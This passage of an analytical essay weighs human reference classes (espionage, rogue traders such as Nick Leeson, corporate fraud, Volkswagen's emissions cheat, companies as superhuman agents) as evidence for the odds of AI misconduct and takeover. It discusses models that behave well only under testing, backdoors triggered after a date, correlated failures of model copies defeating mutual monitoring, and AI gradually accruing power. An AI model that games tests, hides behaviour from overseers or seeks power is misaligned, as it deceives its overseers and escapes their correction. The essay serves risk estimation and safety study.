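Much of the difference probably comes from what investigators counted. A worker who damages a cable in an argument with a foreman could be one of the 32. According to Bunn and Sagan, many acts of nuclear sabotage seem intended to send a message to management, including two well-known cases. In 2012 someone appears to have put coolant in the oil system of a backup generator at the San Onofre plant in California. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, acting with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor vessel at Koeberg in South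 Africa before the plant had begun operating. Neither act seems to have been an attempt to release radiation. Estimating the rate of disasters from the rate of minor sabotage would therefore give a figure that is far too high.

### Multiplying by the number of AI systems

The simplest way to apply the espionage rate to AI is to multiply it by the number of AI systems in trusted positions. GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users give a plausible scale. If each user has one AI assistant, and each assistant is as likely to become a spy as a cleared employee, we should expect 1.3 million × 0.36 per million, or about 0.47, new spies a year. If the assistants act independently, the chance of at least one new spy in a year is about 37%.

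The result depends on counting each assistant as one employee, which is only one way to count. Suppose each user has a one-hour conversation on each of 250 working days. One could add up the hours and treat every 2,000 as an employee-year. Or one could treat every conversation as a new recruit, because the AI model typically starts each one afresh, and give each recruit the risk of a ten-year career.

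| What counts as an employee | Amount per year | Expected spies per year |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant for each user | 1.3 million employee-years | 0.46 |
| 2,000 hours of use | 162,500 employee-years | 0.06 |
| Each conversation, with a ten-year career's risk | 325 million recruits | about 1,160 |

The highest estimate is 20,000 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same rate and the same amount of AI use. None of the units is clearly right. Even hours of work aren't comparable, because an AI system can read far more in an hour than a clerk can.

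The human rate also reflects human motives, which are a poor match for an AI system's. Among the offenders since 1990, money was the only or main motive for 37%, and loyalty to another country or cause for 35%. Most of the others acted out of resentment or to please someone. An AI system has no personal debts or divorce costs. Divided loyalty is the closest motive to misalignment, because the person is pursuing an aim that the employer didn't choose. If 35% of the 37 spies with clearances also acted mainly from divided loyalty, the rate for that motive would be about one in 8 million person-years.

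People also know they may go to prison, as nearly all the offenders since 1990 did. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the nearest equivalent for AI, but it's unclear whether this would deter an AI system. The human rate looks too low for AI for this reason, and also because outsiders could recruit an AI system more easily than a person. Friends, relatives or foreign agencies recruited about two-fifths of the recent spies, and each approach put the recruiter at some risk. Someone trying to manipulate an AI model with instructions hidden in a document can test thousands of versions on a copy of the model, if they can get one, and use the version that works.

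The human rate may also be too high as an estimate for AI, because developers can test a model in ways that would be impossible with a person, even though the usual background checks don't apply directly to software. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, testers could evaluate a language model's trustworthiness in a day, because it never tires and they can run huge numbers of automated checks. Those tests may miss a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Polygraphs failed in a similar way with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed his tests.

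### When the staff are copies

Multiplying the human rate by the number of AI systems is unreliable mainly because it treats the systems as separate individuals. Most human spies decide to betray their employer at different times and for their own reasons, so one analyst selling secrets to pay for a divorce hardly changes the chance that a colleague will do the same. Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so if one would leak a file in certain circumstances, the others probably would too.

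An office might have 50 payment clerks, each with a 2% chance of stealing during the year. The clerks could be people who act independently, or they could be copies of one AI model, where there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy steal.

| Event during the year | 50 independent clerks | 50 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of thieves | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody steals | 36% | 98% |
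| At least one steals | 64% | 2% |
| Two particular clerks both steal | 0.04% | 2% |
| Ten or more steal | about 1 in 20 million | 2% |

The office of people and the office of copies have the same average number of thieves, so a forecaster who reported only the average would miss the difference in risk. Which office is safer depends on how many thieves it takes to cause the harm. If one leaked file would be a disaster, the office of copies is much safer, because nothing happens there in 98% of years. If the harm requires ten clerks working together, the people almost never cause it, but the copies do in 2% of years.

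Whether AI systems would defect independently matters for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. One clerk can steal money or leak a file, but many AI systems would normally have to act at once to escape human control in a way that people couldn't reverse. If people defect independently, the chance of thousands defecting at once is close to zero, and the low rate of espionage helps to explain why governments survive their spies. That reassurance doesn't apply to a million copies of one model, because their behavior may be correlated. If the human rate of spying were right for each of the 1.3 million GenAI.mil assistants, the chance of at least one spy among them would be 37% for independent assistants. For fully correlated ones, the chance of any spying would be only 1 in 2.8 million, but all 1.3 million would defect together.

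Organisations deploy very large numbers of copies of a small number of AI models, so there are few independent trials. The relevant unit is therefore the model, and a forecaster needs to estimate how often developers train one with a harmful disposition. A count of spies can't provide that probability, because each spy is one person who betrayed an employer in a population of varied people.

Many safeguards against insiders also assume that people fail independently. If each clerk in an office has a 2% chance of stealing, requiring two signatures for every large payment reduces the chance of theft to 0.04%, provided the clerks are independent. If the clerks were identical copies, the second signature would achieve nothing. The same is true when developers use a copy of a model to monitor the model's work. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another.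 This should help, but vendors train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models could still share some flaws.

People don't always fail independently either. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Thieves reportedly forced both to cooperate by kidnapping their families. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, two of her Sikh bodyguards, a long-standing favourite and a recent recruit, conspired to kill her. In both cases one cause acted on two trusted people at once, which is closer to the situation of identical AI copies than most of Herbig's cases are.

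In practice, copies of a model are not perfectly correlated, because they receive different instructions and documents. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model has a flaw, and each copy of a flawed model has a 50% chance of meeting the circumstances that trigger it. A single copy then has a 2% chance of stealing. In an office of 50 copies, the chance of at least one theft is about 4%, and if the model is flawed, about 25 copies steal.

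Whether operators get a warning depends partly on what triggers the bad behaviour. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000, the 325 million conversations in the example above would produce about 32,500 incidents a year. Operators would probably notice some early and could withdraw the model. But Martin and Mercer also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour after a certain date, and later safety training did not remove this. Every copy of such a model could work honestly for months before the date, and that record would be no evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

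## Rogue traders and other failures of delegated agents

Disloyal staff are one case of the principal-agent problem, which the East India Company's directors also faced. A principal is a person or firm that has somebody else, the agent, act for it. Trouble arises when the agent knows things the principal doesn't and wants something different. Bank traders who gambled with their employers' money are easier to study than spies or the Company's officers, because the banks measured the damage in money and official inquiries reconstructed how the traders hid it.

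### What delegation costs

In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard definition of agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on proving his good faith, and the value the principal still loses because the agent doesn't do exactly what the principal would have wanted. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems, uses "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does.

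Suppose a trader can add $100,000 to his bonus by hiding a loss. There is a 25% chance that the bank will find out and dismiss him, though he would keep the bonus. Cheating pays unless the job is worth at least $400,000 more to him than his next-best one, because 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000. In general, a purely selfish agent stays honest if

chance of getting caught × what he would then lose ≥ what he gains by cheating.

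Each of the usual remedies changes one part of this inequality. Monitoring raises the chance of getting caught. Limits on what the trader may buy and sell reduce what he can gain. Incentives, such as high pay or a bonus that the bank can take back, raise what he would lose if caught. A bank that relied on pay alone would have to offer him $400,000 more than he could earn elsewhere, an excess economists call an agency rent. If better monitoring doubled the chance of catching him, $200,000 would be enough.

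Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out, however, that contracts between people usually, and perhaps necessarily, fail to cover every situation. They compare this to AI, where a designer who gives a system an objective also can't specify the right behaviour in every circumstance.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its futures business in Singapore. His authorised work, which the bank called switching, was to exploit small differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges in the price of futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares. He was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell the same amount on the other, so that a rise or fall in the index would cost the bank almost nothing.

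After the bank collapsed in February 1995, the government asked the Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, to investigate. The board's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) found that Leeson had traded without authority almost from his arrival. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces many of the inquiry's figures, explains how he hid it. In July 1992 he set up account 88888 as an error account, where a firm puts trades it can't reconcile immediately. He had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London. He then traded on the exchange between account 88888 and the accounts for authorised business, and had his settlement staff change the recorded prices afterwards. On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 contracts at 17,810, but the bank's books showed 18,815. This moved about ¥1.5 billion of false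 profit into an authorised account and left a matching loss in 88888.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

The losses grew so quickly at the end partly because Leeson had sold nearly 71,000 options, which would make money only if the Nikkei stayed near its late-1994 level. An earthquake hit Kobe on 17 January 1995 and the index fell. Three days later he bought 10,814 futures contracts expiring in March, betting on a recovery. He held 27,158 by 27 January and 55,206 by 22 February.

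Brown and Steenbeek (2000), in *Doubling*, studied daily prices and trading volumes for Leeson's whole time in Singapore and concluded that he had probably kept doubling his position as prices fell. A gambler doing the same with a coin bets £1, then £2 if he loses, then £4, and stops at the first win, which always leaves him £1 ahead. If he can afford ten bets in a row, he wins £1 in 1,023 rounds out of 1,024 and loses £1,023 in the other. His record looks excellent until the losing round, which has about a 62% chance of coming within 1,000 rounds. Leeson came close to a recovery of this kind. At one point in early February he had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

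Barings had about £350 million of capital. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks the bank might have survived if its managers had discovered the loss at the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 the loss was £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million. About a quarter of the gross loss came on a single day.

### Why nobody stopped him

Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office, which records, confirms and settles trades. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four of his duties. A regional manager assured them that Leeson would do so immediately, but he never did.

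Other warnings also had no effect. According to Hansard (1995), Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that managers in London thought they were lending over £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and that the managers did not ask why. The Independent reports that on 5 January the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in account 88888, and that it wrote to a senior Barings manager six days later. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, passed on rumours that Barings could not meet its obligations in Singapore. According to The Herald, this caused little concern in London.

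The monitoring produced evidence, but the people who received it were agents too. Leeson's bosses believed he had made $46 million in 1994, when he had lost $296 million, and proposed to pay him a bonus of $720,000. Senior executives' pay also depended heavily on profits from this kind of trading, so those who questioned Leeson's results put their own bonuses at risk. The simple inequality above treats the principal as a single party who wants to know the truth. Barings' shareholders may have wanted to know it, but several layers of management separated them from Leeson's trading in Singapore.

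Leeson fled on 23 February, leaving a note that read "I'm Sorry". German police arrested him in Frankfurt, and Caproasia (2015) reports that he pleaded guilty in Singapore to two counts of deception and received six and a half years in prison. The Dutch bank ING took over Barings. The inquiry never learned his motives or whether he had acted alone.

### Five more traders

Five other cases are about as well known. All five traders went to prison.

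| Trader and firm | Loss | Years undetected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa Bank, New York | $1.1 billion | about 11 | He confessed in a letter to the bank's president in 1995 |
| Yasuo Hamanaka, Sumitomo Corporation | $2.6 billion | about 10 | He confessed in 1996, after regulators had begun investigating the copper market |
| John Rusnak, Allfirst, a US subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks | $691 million | about 5 | Staff checked his currency trades in 2002 and found that some were fictitious |
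| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | €4.9 billion | about 2½ | The bank checked a large trade in 2008 with the supposed other party, who knew nothing of it |
| Kweku Adoboli, UBS, London | $2.3 billion | about 3 | He confessed by email in 2011, after accountants had questioned his trades |

Three of the five traders confessed, two of them after someone had started asking questions. Société Générale's checks had raised more than 70 alerts about Kerviel before anyone fully investigated one. After Daiwa's managers received Iguchi's letter, they kept the loss from American regulators for about two months, and the regulators then expelled the bank from the United States.

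Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli had all worked in the offices that process or check trades before they became traders, so they knew which checks a false entry had to pass. Understanding the controls may make an agent more dangerous, but many honest traders have the same background, and we can't tell whether it raises the risk without knowing how many.

### Attempting a rate

International capital rules require banks to record losses from failures of staff, systems and procedures, including "unauthorised activity", a category of internal fraud that covers rogue trading. Some banks also pool their records anonymously through industry bodies. The published totals usually combine all internal fraud, so they don't separate a rogue trader's losses from a cashier's theft. They also cover only member banks and losses above a minimum size, and they don't give the number of traders, so they can't be used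 to calculate a rate per trader-year.

Estimating a rough rate per bank-year requires assuming a number of banks. Five of the six cases, including Leeson's, happened at banks (the sixth, Sumitomo, is a trading company), and all five came to light between 1995 and 2011. If about 100 banks in the world had trading desks large enough to lose half a billion dollars, those 17 years contain 1,700 bank-years, and the rate is about 0.3% a year. It would be 0.6% with 50 such banks and 0.1% with 300. At 0.3%, a bank would have about a 6% chance of at least one such loss in 20 years. If each of the 100 banks employed 500 traders, the rate would be about 6 per million trader-years, roughly 16 times the rate of known spying among Americans with security clearances since 1990.

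This calculation is biased in both directions. The period begins and ends with a famous case, which makes the rate too high. If no other loss of this size had occurred at any of these banks by 2025, extending the period to that year would reduce the rate to about 0.16%. The list itself biases the rate downward, because it comes from memory of famous disasters and may omit some, and because it can't include a trader who hid a large position and quietly closed it at a profit. Kerviel had a hidden profit of about €1.4 billion at the end of 2007, and if he had found a way to close his positions then, nobody might ever have known about them.

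The rate also counts harmful unauthorised acts whether or not they were disasters for the principal. Only Barings collapsed, so the rate of collapse is about 0.06% per bank-year, based on one case.

### Hanson's argument from the agency literature

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that builds gradually. People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, such as reported profits or few complaints. Some systems come to seek influence, and they behave well as long as good behaviour helps them get it. Eventually people depend on these systems so much that they couldn't recover if many failed at once.

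In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano's scenario is about agents who serve their principals badly, a problem economists have studied at length. He finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If a principal loses a tenth of the value of whatever she delegates, delegating ten times as much work makes her lose ten times as much, but she is still far better off than if she had delegated nothing. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off than without AI, and Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports this.

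He adds that economists have identified many factors that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but have not found that smarter agents are worse when all else is equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, yet the rents in them are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing a steward to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable steward, and he suspects the opposite.

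All else might not be equal with AI, though. Copies of one model could find it easier to coordinate than human employees do, and people may be less able to check an AI's work as the work gets harder. Hanson lists both among the things that make agents harder to manage. He also argues that even severe agency problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them long before anyone knows the details, but that doesn't affect the probability of a catastrophe.

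In the discussion under Hanson's essay, S. Phelps describes a 2023 study in which models based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The older model adjusted its behaviour more when the principal had less information, while the newer one kept more rigidly to what it had learned in training. A study of two old models on one task can't settle whether more capable models make worse agents, but its results do not show a simple trend in either direction.

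### Christiano's answer

Christiano argued that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents, which would make AI systems collectively richer and more influential. People might also become richer in absolute terms, but they would no longer be the only powerful group and could lose badly in a later conflict with the AI systems. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

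If Christiano is right, the size of the loss on each delegated task is a poor guide to the danger. A banking analogy is a trader who skims a modest amount every year, never bankrupts anybody, and eventually owns enough shares to replace the board. Hanson had acknowledged a similar possibility, writing that AI systems might earn income, save it and eventually control most capital, but he treated this as a separate, well-known concern and not as a failure of agency. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what counts as an agency failure, and a base rate taken from rogue traders leaves out the outcome that Christiano fears most.

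### Whether the models apply

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether principal-agent models could support either side of the debate over AI risk, and concluded that the models provide little evidence. Economists rarely model a principal who is less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, and small changes in the assumptions can completely change the results.

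Their most important objection is that the principal in these models almost always knows every action available to the agent, though not which one he takes. In many AI scenarios, the principal doesn't know every action available. In an example they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to de-acidify the oceans, and it invents a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unwittingly rewards something disastrous. He suggested that economists give such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. The absence of catastrophes from the models is therefore weak evidence that AI won't cause one.

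Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that if models that leave this out explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. The Barings case partly supports him. The bank's senior managers understood little about the business and did not know that Leeson was selling options, yet the result was no worse than the bank's bankruptcy. But selling options was a well-known activity that Leeson's instructions prohibited, and any of his bosses could have imagined it, so the case provides little evidence about actions that the principal has never thought of.

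Carlier and Davidson also noted that competition could reduce the rents of AI agents, because copying an AI is much easier than training another person, and a principal choosing among many similar agents can pick the easiest to manage. This counts against Christiano's scenario, though copies of a single model might all demand, or take, the same rent.

### Ledgers, capital and courts

Auditors can check a trader's gains and losses because they are sums of money. Futures exchanges also recalculate each position every day and demand cash to cover losses, which is why Leeson had to keep asking London for more. He received $835 million in January and February 1995. An AI system that gradually tilted its advice towards its own ends would not trigger a demand for cash, and there might be no agreed measure of the damage. AI is easier to audit in other ways, because a developer can record everything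 a system writes and run it again on the same input. But records help only if somebody reads them, and the details of account 88888 went unread in one of the files that Singapore sent to London.

A trader's losses are also limited, because exchanges and lenders stop dealing with a firm that can't pay. Even Barings, which lost more than twice its capital, lost less than £1 billion. Kerviel's positions reached about €50 billion, more than the market value of his bank, but the loss was only a tenth of the positions' size. These limits don't imply that the failures of agents are naturally limited in other settings, just as records of car accidents can't be used to estimate the worst possible accident on a ship, which carries far more people. Rogue trading cases provide some evidence of how often agents abuse their positions, but the size of a bank limits how much harm those cases could ever include.

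Finally, the traders had no control over the institutions that constrained them, such as the courts and the central bank. Rules required banks to hold capital against losses, and courts could imprison a trader who fled abroad. These protections were imperfect, and the Bank of England had given Barings an "informal concession" on the rule about reporting large exposures and took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The six traders also failed at different times and for separate reasons. If the same AI model traded for fifty banks and also worked for their auditors and regulators, one flaw could affect all of them at once.

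Hanson's critics have looked to politics for agents without such constraints. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, answers the example of the child monarch with two real child monarchs. Edward V of England was deposed and probably killed by his protector, Richard III, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument depends entirely on assuming that institutions or rivals will stop AI systems from abusing their positions.

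Armstrong chose his rulers because their agents had overthrown them, so his examples can't show how often this happens, as one commenter on his essay objected. The commenter suggested that a better test would be whether advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones. If they did not, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability between principal and agent doesn't make betrayal more likely. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter counted the cases. Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question, because he discussed how dangerous AI agents would be on average, while Christiano's worry could come true if even one sufficiently powerful system turned on its principals.

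## Corporate fraud and corporate power

Nick Leeson deceived the bank he worked for, whereas in corporate fraud a company's managers deceive outsiders, usually shareholders or a regulator. Companies are a useful comparison for AI partly because economists have estimated how much corporate fraud goes undiscovered, and there is no comparable estimate for spies or rogue traders. Large companies can also do things that no single person can, so some writers treat companies as superhuman agents that people have lived with for centuries.

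### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

The American energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of large American public companies, did not survive the scandal. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely. Meanwhile, journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were searching the same companies for similar fraud.

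Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate the detection rate. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Managers had not foreseen the scrutiny, so it could change whether they were caught but could not have deterred them.

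The most common type of misconduct was misstated accounts, excluding simple clerical errors. The published totals imply that 51 (14.4%) of the 353 former Andersen clients and 117 (4.9%) of the other 2,404 companies had to correct such accounts. If both groups misstated their accounts equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's former clients, then ordinary scrutiny exposed 34% (4.9 ÷ 14.4) of the cases in the other group.

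Good evidence supports the first assumption. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct between 1998 and 2000. Dyck and his co-authors repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, and found no significant difference.

The second assumption can't be exactly true. About a quarter of the former clients may have kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. If the scrutiny missed some cases, the real detection rate is lower than the estimate and more fraud is hidden. For example, if it exposed only 80% of cases, an estimated detection rate of 33% should be about 27%. The scandal probably made other companies' auditors more careful, which would also make the estimate too high.

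### From known frauds to actual frauds

The table gives the results for four types of misconduct. The second column is the share of large companies that were committing it in an average year between 1998 and 2005 and were eventually caught. The fourth column is this share divided by the detection rate for that type, and the last is the same share divided by 33%.

| Type of misconduct | Caught | Detection rate | Actual share at that rate | Actual share at 33% |
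|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 0.8% | 29% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Misconduct that led to action by the US markets regulator | 2.6% | 52% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| All securities fraud | 3.4% | 47% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Misstated accounts | 13.5% | 34% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The headline figure covers all securities fraud, which means misleading investors about something that matters to them. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332 gives 10.2% (95% interval 7 to 14%), so about one large company in ten was committing securities fraud in any given year. These are alleged frauds, because the companies almost always settle the lawsuits before a verdict.

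The 33% comes from combining frauds exposed by auditors with misstated accounts, the two types that new auditors were most likely to find. Using it for all securities fraud assumes that other kinds are just as hard to discover. For example, shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued it for failing to disclose that its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival. If such frauds are easier to discover than misstated accounts, the actual share could be closer to 7% than 10%.

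*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an early draft of the same study, estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies committed fraud, compared with 10% in the published version. Other methods mostly give figures somewhat higher than 10%. In one survey, 169 finance chiefs thought that 18% of companies manipulated their earnings to misrepresent performance.

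The 10% is also higher than the yearly chance of starting a fraud, because one fraud can last several years. The 241 known securities frauds covered 464 company-years, or just under two years each. If undiscovered frauds last as long, about 5.3% of companies start one each year, and the chance that a company starts at least one in ten years is about 42% (1 − 0.947^10). Using 10% as the yearly rate would give 65%.

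### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen committed a different kind of fraud by selling a product that met regulators' standards only during testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

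The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. This worked because the official test followed a fixed procedure, in which the car ran through a set pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory while nobody steered.

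Regulators therefore couldn't learn from a passed test whether a car had the cheating software, because cars that complied with the rules and cars with the software would both pass. If a regulator had thought there was a 5% chance that a model contained it, that estimate should still have been about 5% after a thousand passes.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation. In 2014 their analysis raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen first denied using the software, then admitted it in September 2015. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars in the United States at about 590,000 and says the company also lied to investigators and obstructed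 justice. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees.

Because the cars shared their software, evidence against a few of them was also evidence against the rest of the fleet, as it would be with copies of an AI model. But AI developers face a harder version of the problem. Volkswagen's software could recognise only the test its programmers had in mind, while a capable AI system might recognise tests nobody had told it about, including unusual ones. It might also learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, in which case there would be no conspirators for investigators to question.

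One famous case shows that a long record of good test results can be worthless, though a single case can't show how common cheating on product tests is. The case matters when a forecaster uses such a record to argue for a low probability of AI catastrophe.

### A rate of misconduct

Corporate fraud is common, but it rarely causes a disaster for anyone beyond the company and the people who deal with it. If the 241 known securities frauds were roughly a third of the total, there were about 730 in eight years, and none came close to causing a loss of human control or human extinction.

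If more than 0.4% of frauds led to catastrophe, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none in about 730 frauds. The real rate must be far lower, because misleading shareholders does not enable a company to take over the world. The 10% can therefore serve as a rough rate of concealed misconduct by a capable agent under supervision, but multiplying it by the number of AI systems would not help estimate the probability of takeover.

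Dyck and colleagues use earlier studies to estimate that a fraud costs a company about 25% of its market value if it is discovered and 11% if it is not. Averaged over all large companies, fraud destroys about 1.6% of shareholder value each year, which would have been $830 billion across the American stock market in 2021.

The 10% applies directly to some AI developers, such as Google and Meta, because they are part of large public companies. If six developers each independently had a 10% chance of committing securities fraud in a given year, the chance that at least one was doing it would be 47% (1 − 0.9^6). They would probably not be independent. The estimated share of large companies committing fraud was 14.6% in 2000 and 2001, around the peak of the technology boom, and fell to 7.0% by 2004 and 2005, so a boom in AI might raise the rate for all the developers together.

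These figures concern what companies tell investors. There is no equivalent count of companies that mislead regulators about the safety of their AI. Outsiders have fewer ways to check a safety claim than a set of accounts, which suggests that a smaller share of misleading safety claims would be detected.

### Organisations as superhuman agents

Companies can also serve as an analogy for the AI systems themselves. Freitas-Groff uses companies and governments as a reference class for takeover because they combine many minds into something arguably more intelligent than any person. A company can design and build an airliner, for example, which nobody could do alone. He measures how much companies and governments control in several ways.

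| Measure | Share | Share after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Government assets, as a share of global assets | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Workers employed by government in OECD (mostly rich) countries | 17.9% | 9.0% |
| US central government spending, as a share of GDP | 33.0% | 16.5% |
| All US government spending, as a share of GDP | 43.7% | 21.9% |
| Corporate assets, as a share of global assets | 53.6% | 26.8% |
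| People who are citizens of a state | 99.9% | 50.0% |

He halves each figure because, as with species, he gives equal weight to a slow AI and to one whose speed depends on its computing power. Here the slow AI controls almost nothing in its first decades, and the fast one gets the whole share within ten years. The result is a range of 4.7% to 50%, with a weighted average of 20%.

The figure for companies alone is 26.8%, or 53.6% before the halving. The low end of the range comes from government assets and the high end from citizenship. Citizenship is a poor measure of control, because a state doesn't decide how someone spends her money or time just because she is a citizen.

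The more serious problem is that people own companies. If a pension fund holds shares in a company on behalf of retired teachers, the company's factories belong indirectly to those teachers. Whether the company or its owners control the factories depends on how much influence the owners have over its managers. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that it is hard to separate an organisation's resources from its members'. He adds that people willingly give resources to organisations but might not give them to an AI, so the estimated shares of resources may be too high. They may be too low if AI is more intelligent than organisations.

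A forecaster gets about 54% by counting everything companies own as outside human control, but about zero by counting it as belonging to shareholders. So forecasters can't use this reference class to determine how much an AI would take.

Freitas-Groff also considered using organisations to estimate the probability of extinction. For example, the self-employed share of American workers has fallen from nearly all before the Industrial Revolution to about 10%. He decided against this approach because people who leave self-employment to join a company become part of something larger but do not die.

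### Grace's argument

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts) uses companies to challenge a common argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk). The argument has three steps. First, people will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for people, because good ones are hard to specify. Third, such systems will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power.

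She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation", and most of the argument still seems to work. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. "Maximise revenue" is easy to state and useful for a while, but a company that pursued it without limit could do great harm. Companies are also more capable than individuals, so they can gain more power. Yet hardly anybody expects them to end human control, although large ones have existed for centuries. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. There may be good reasons companies are safe, such as being made of people or not being coherent or clever enough, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to explain why those reasons don't also apply to AI.

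The lack of past catastrophes caused by companies is weaker statistical evidence of low risk than it seems. The rate per company must be tiny because there have been millions of companies, but the question is whether any company takes over, and the evidence on that should be counted in years. Suppose 400 years have passed since the first great trading companies. If the yearly risk had been high enough to add up to a 31% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in those 400 years. If only the 75 years or so of modern multinationals count, the 31% rises to 86%. These are upper limits, not estimates. Few people would put the risk from companies anywhere near them, but that confidence comes from knowing how companies work rather than from the historical record.

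Grace's argument is stronger as a challenge to the reasoning, since a single clear counterexample would refute the claim that capable agents with imperfect goals always take over. Whether companies are such a counterexample depends on how closely they fit the description. Even the largest private employer has only about two million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000. It can grow only by recruiting and training more people, who bring their own aims. By contrast, an AI developer can run twice as many copies of its model by buying more computing power.

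Scale is another reason to worry less about a single AI system. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his time. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would be far less capable than a large company, so the good record of companies should be reassuring about one such system, but much less so about millions of copies working together.

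The estimate also depends on which organisations the reference class includes. Governments, like companies, combine many minds, and the largest are more powerful than any company. Their record is much worse. They killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and several now hold nuclear weapons that could kill many more. Including governments therefore makes the class look less safe, though it adds no example of a complete takeover, since no government has ever ruled everyone.

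Governments are also part of the reason companies have done so little harm. They tax companies, break them up and forbid them to keep armies. The East India Company, which had its own army and operated six months' travel from London, conquered much of India. A forecaster who uses the record of companies as evidence about AI therefore assumes that something stronger than the AI will restrain it.

### Which restraints would carry over

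Companies need people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Suppose a plot needs 100 employees and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). If AI systems did most of the work and only five people had to know, that chance would be about 10%.

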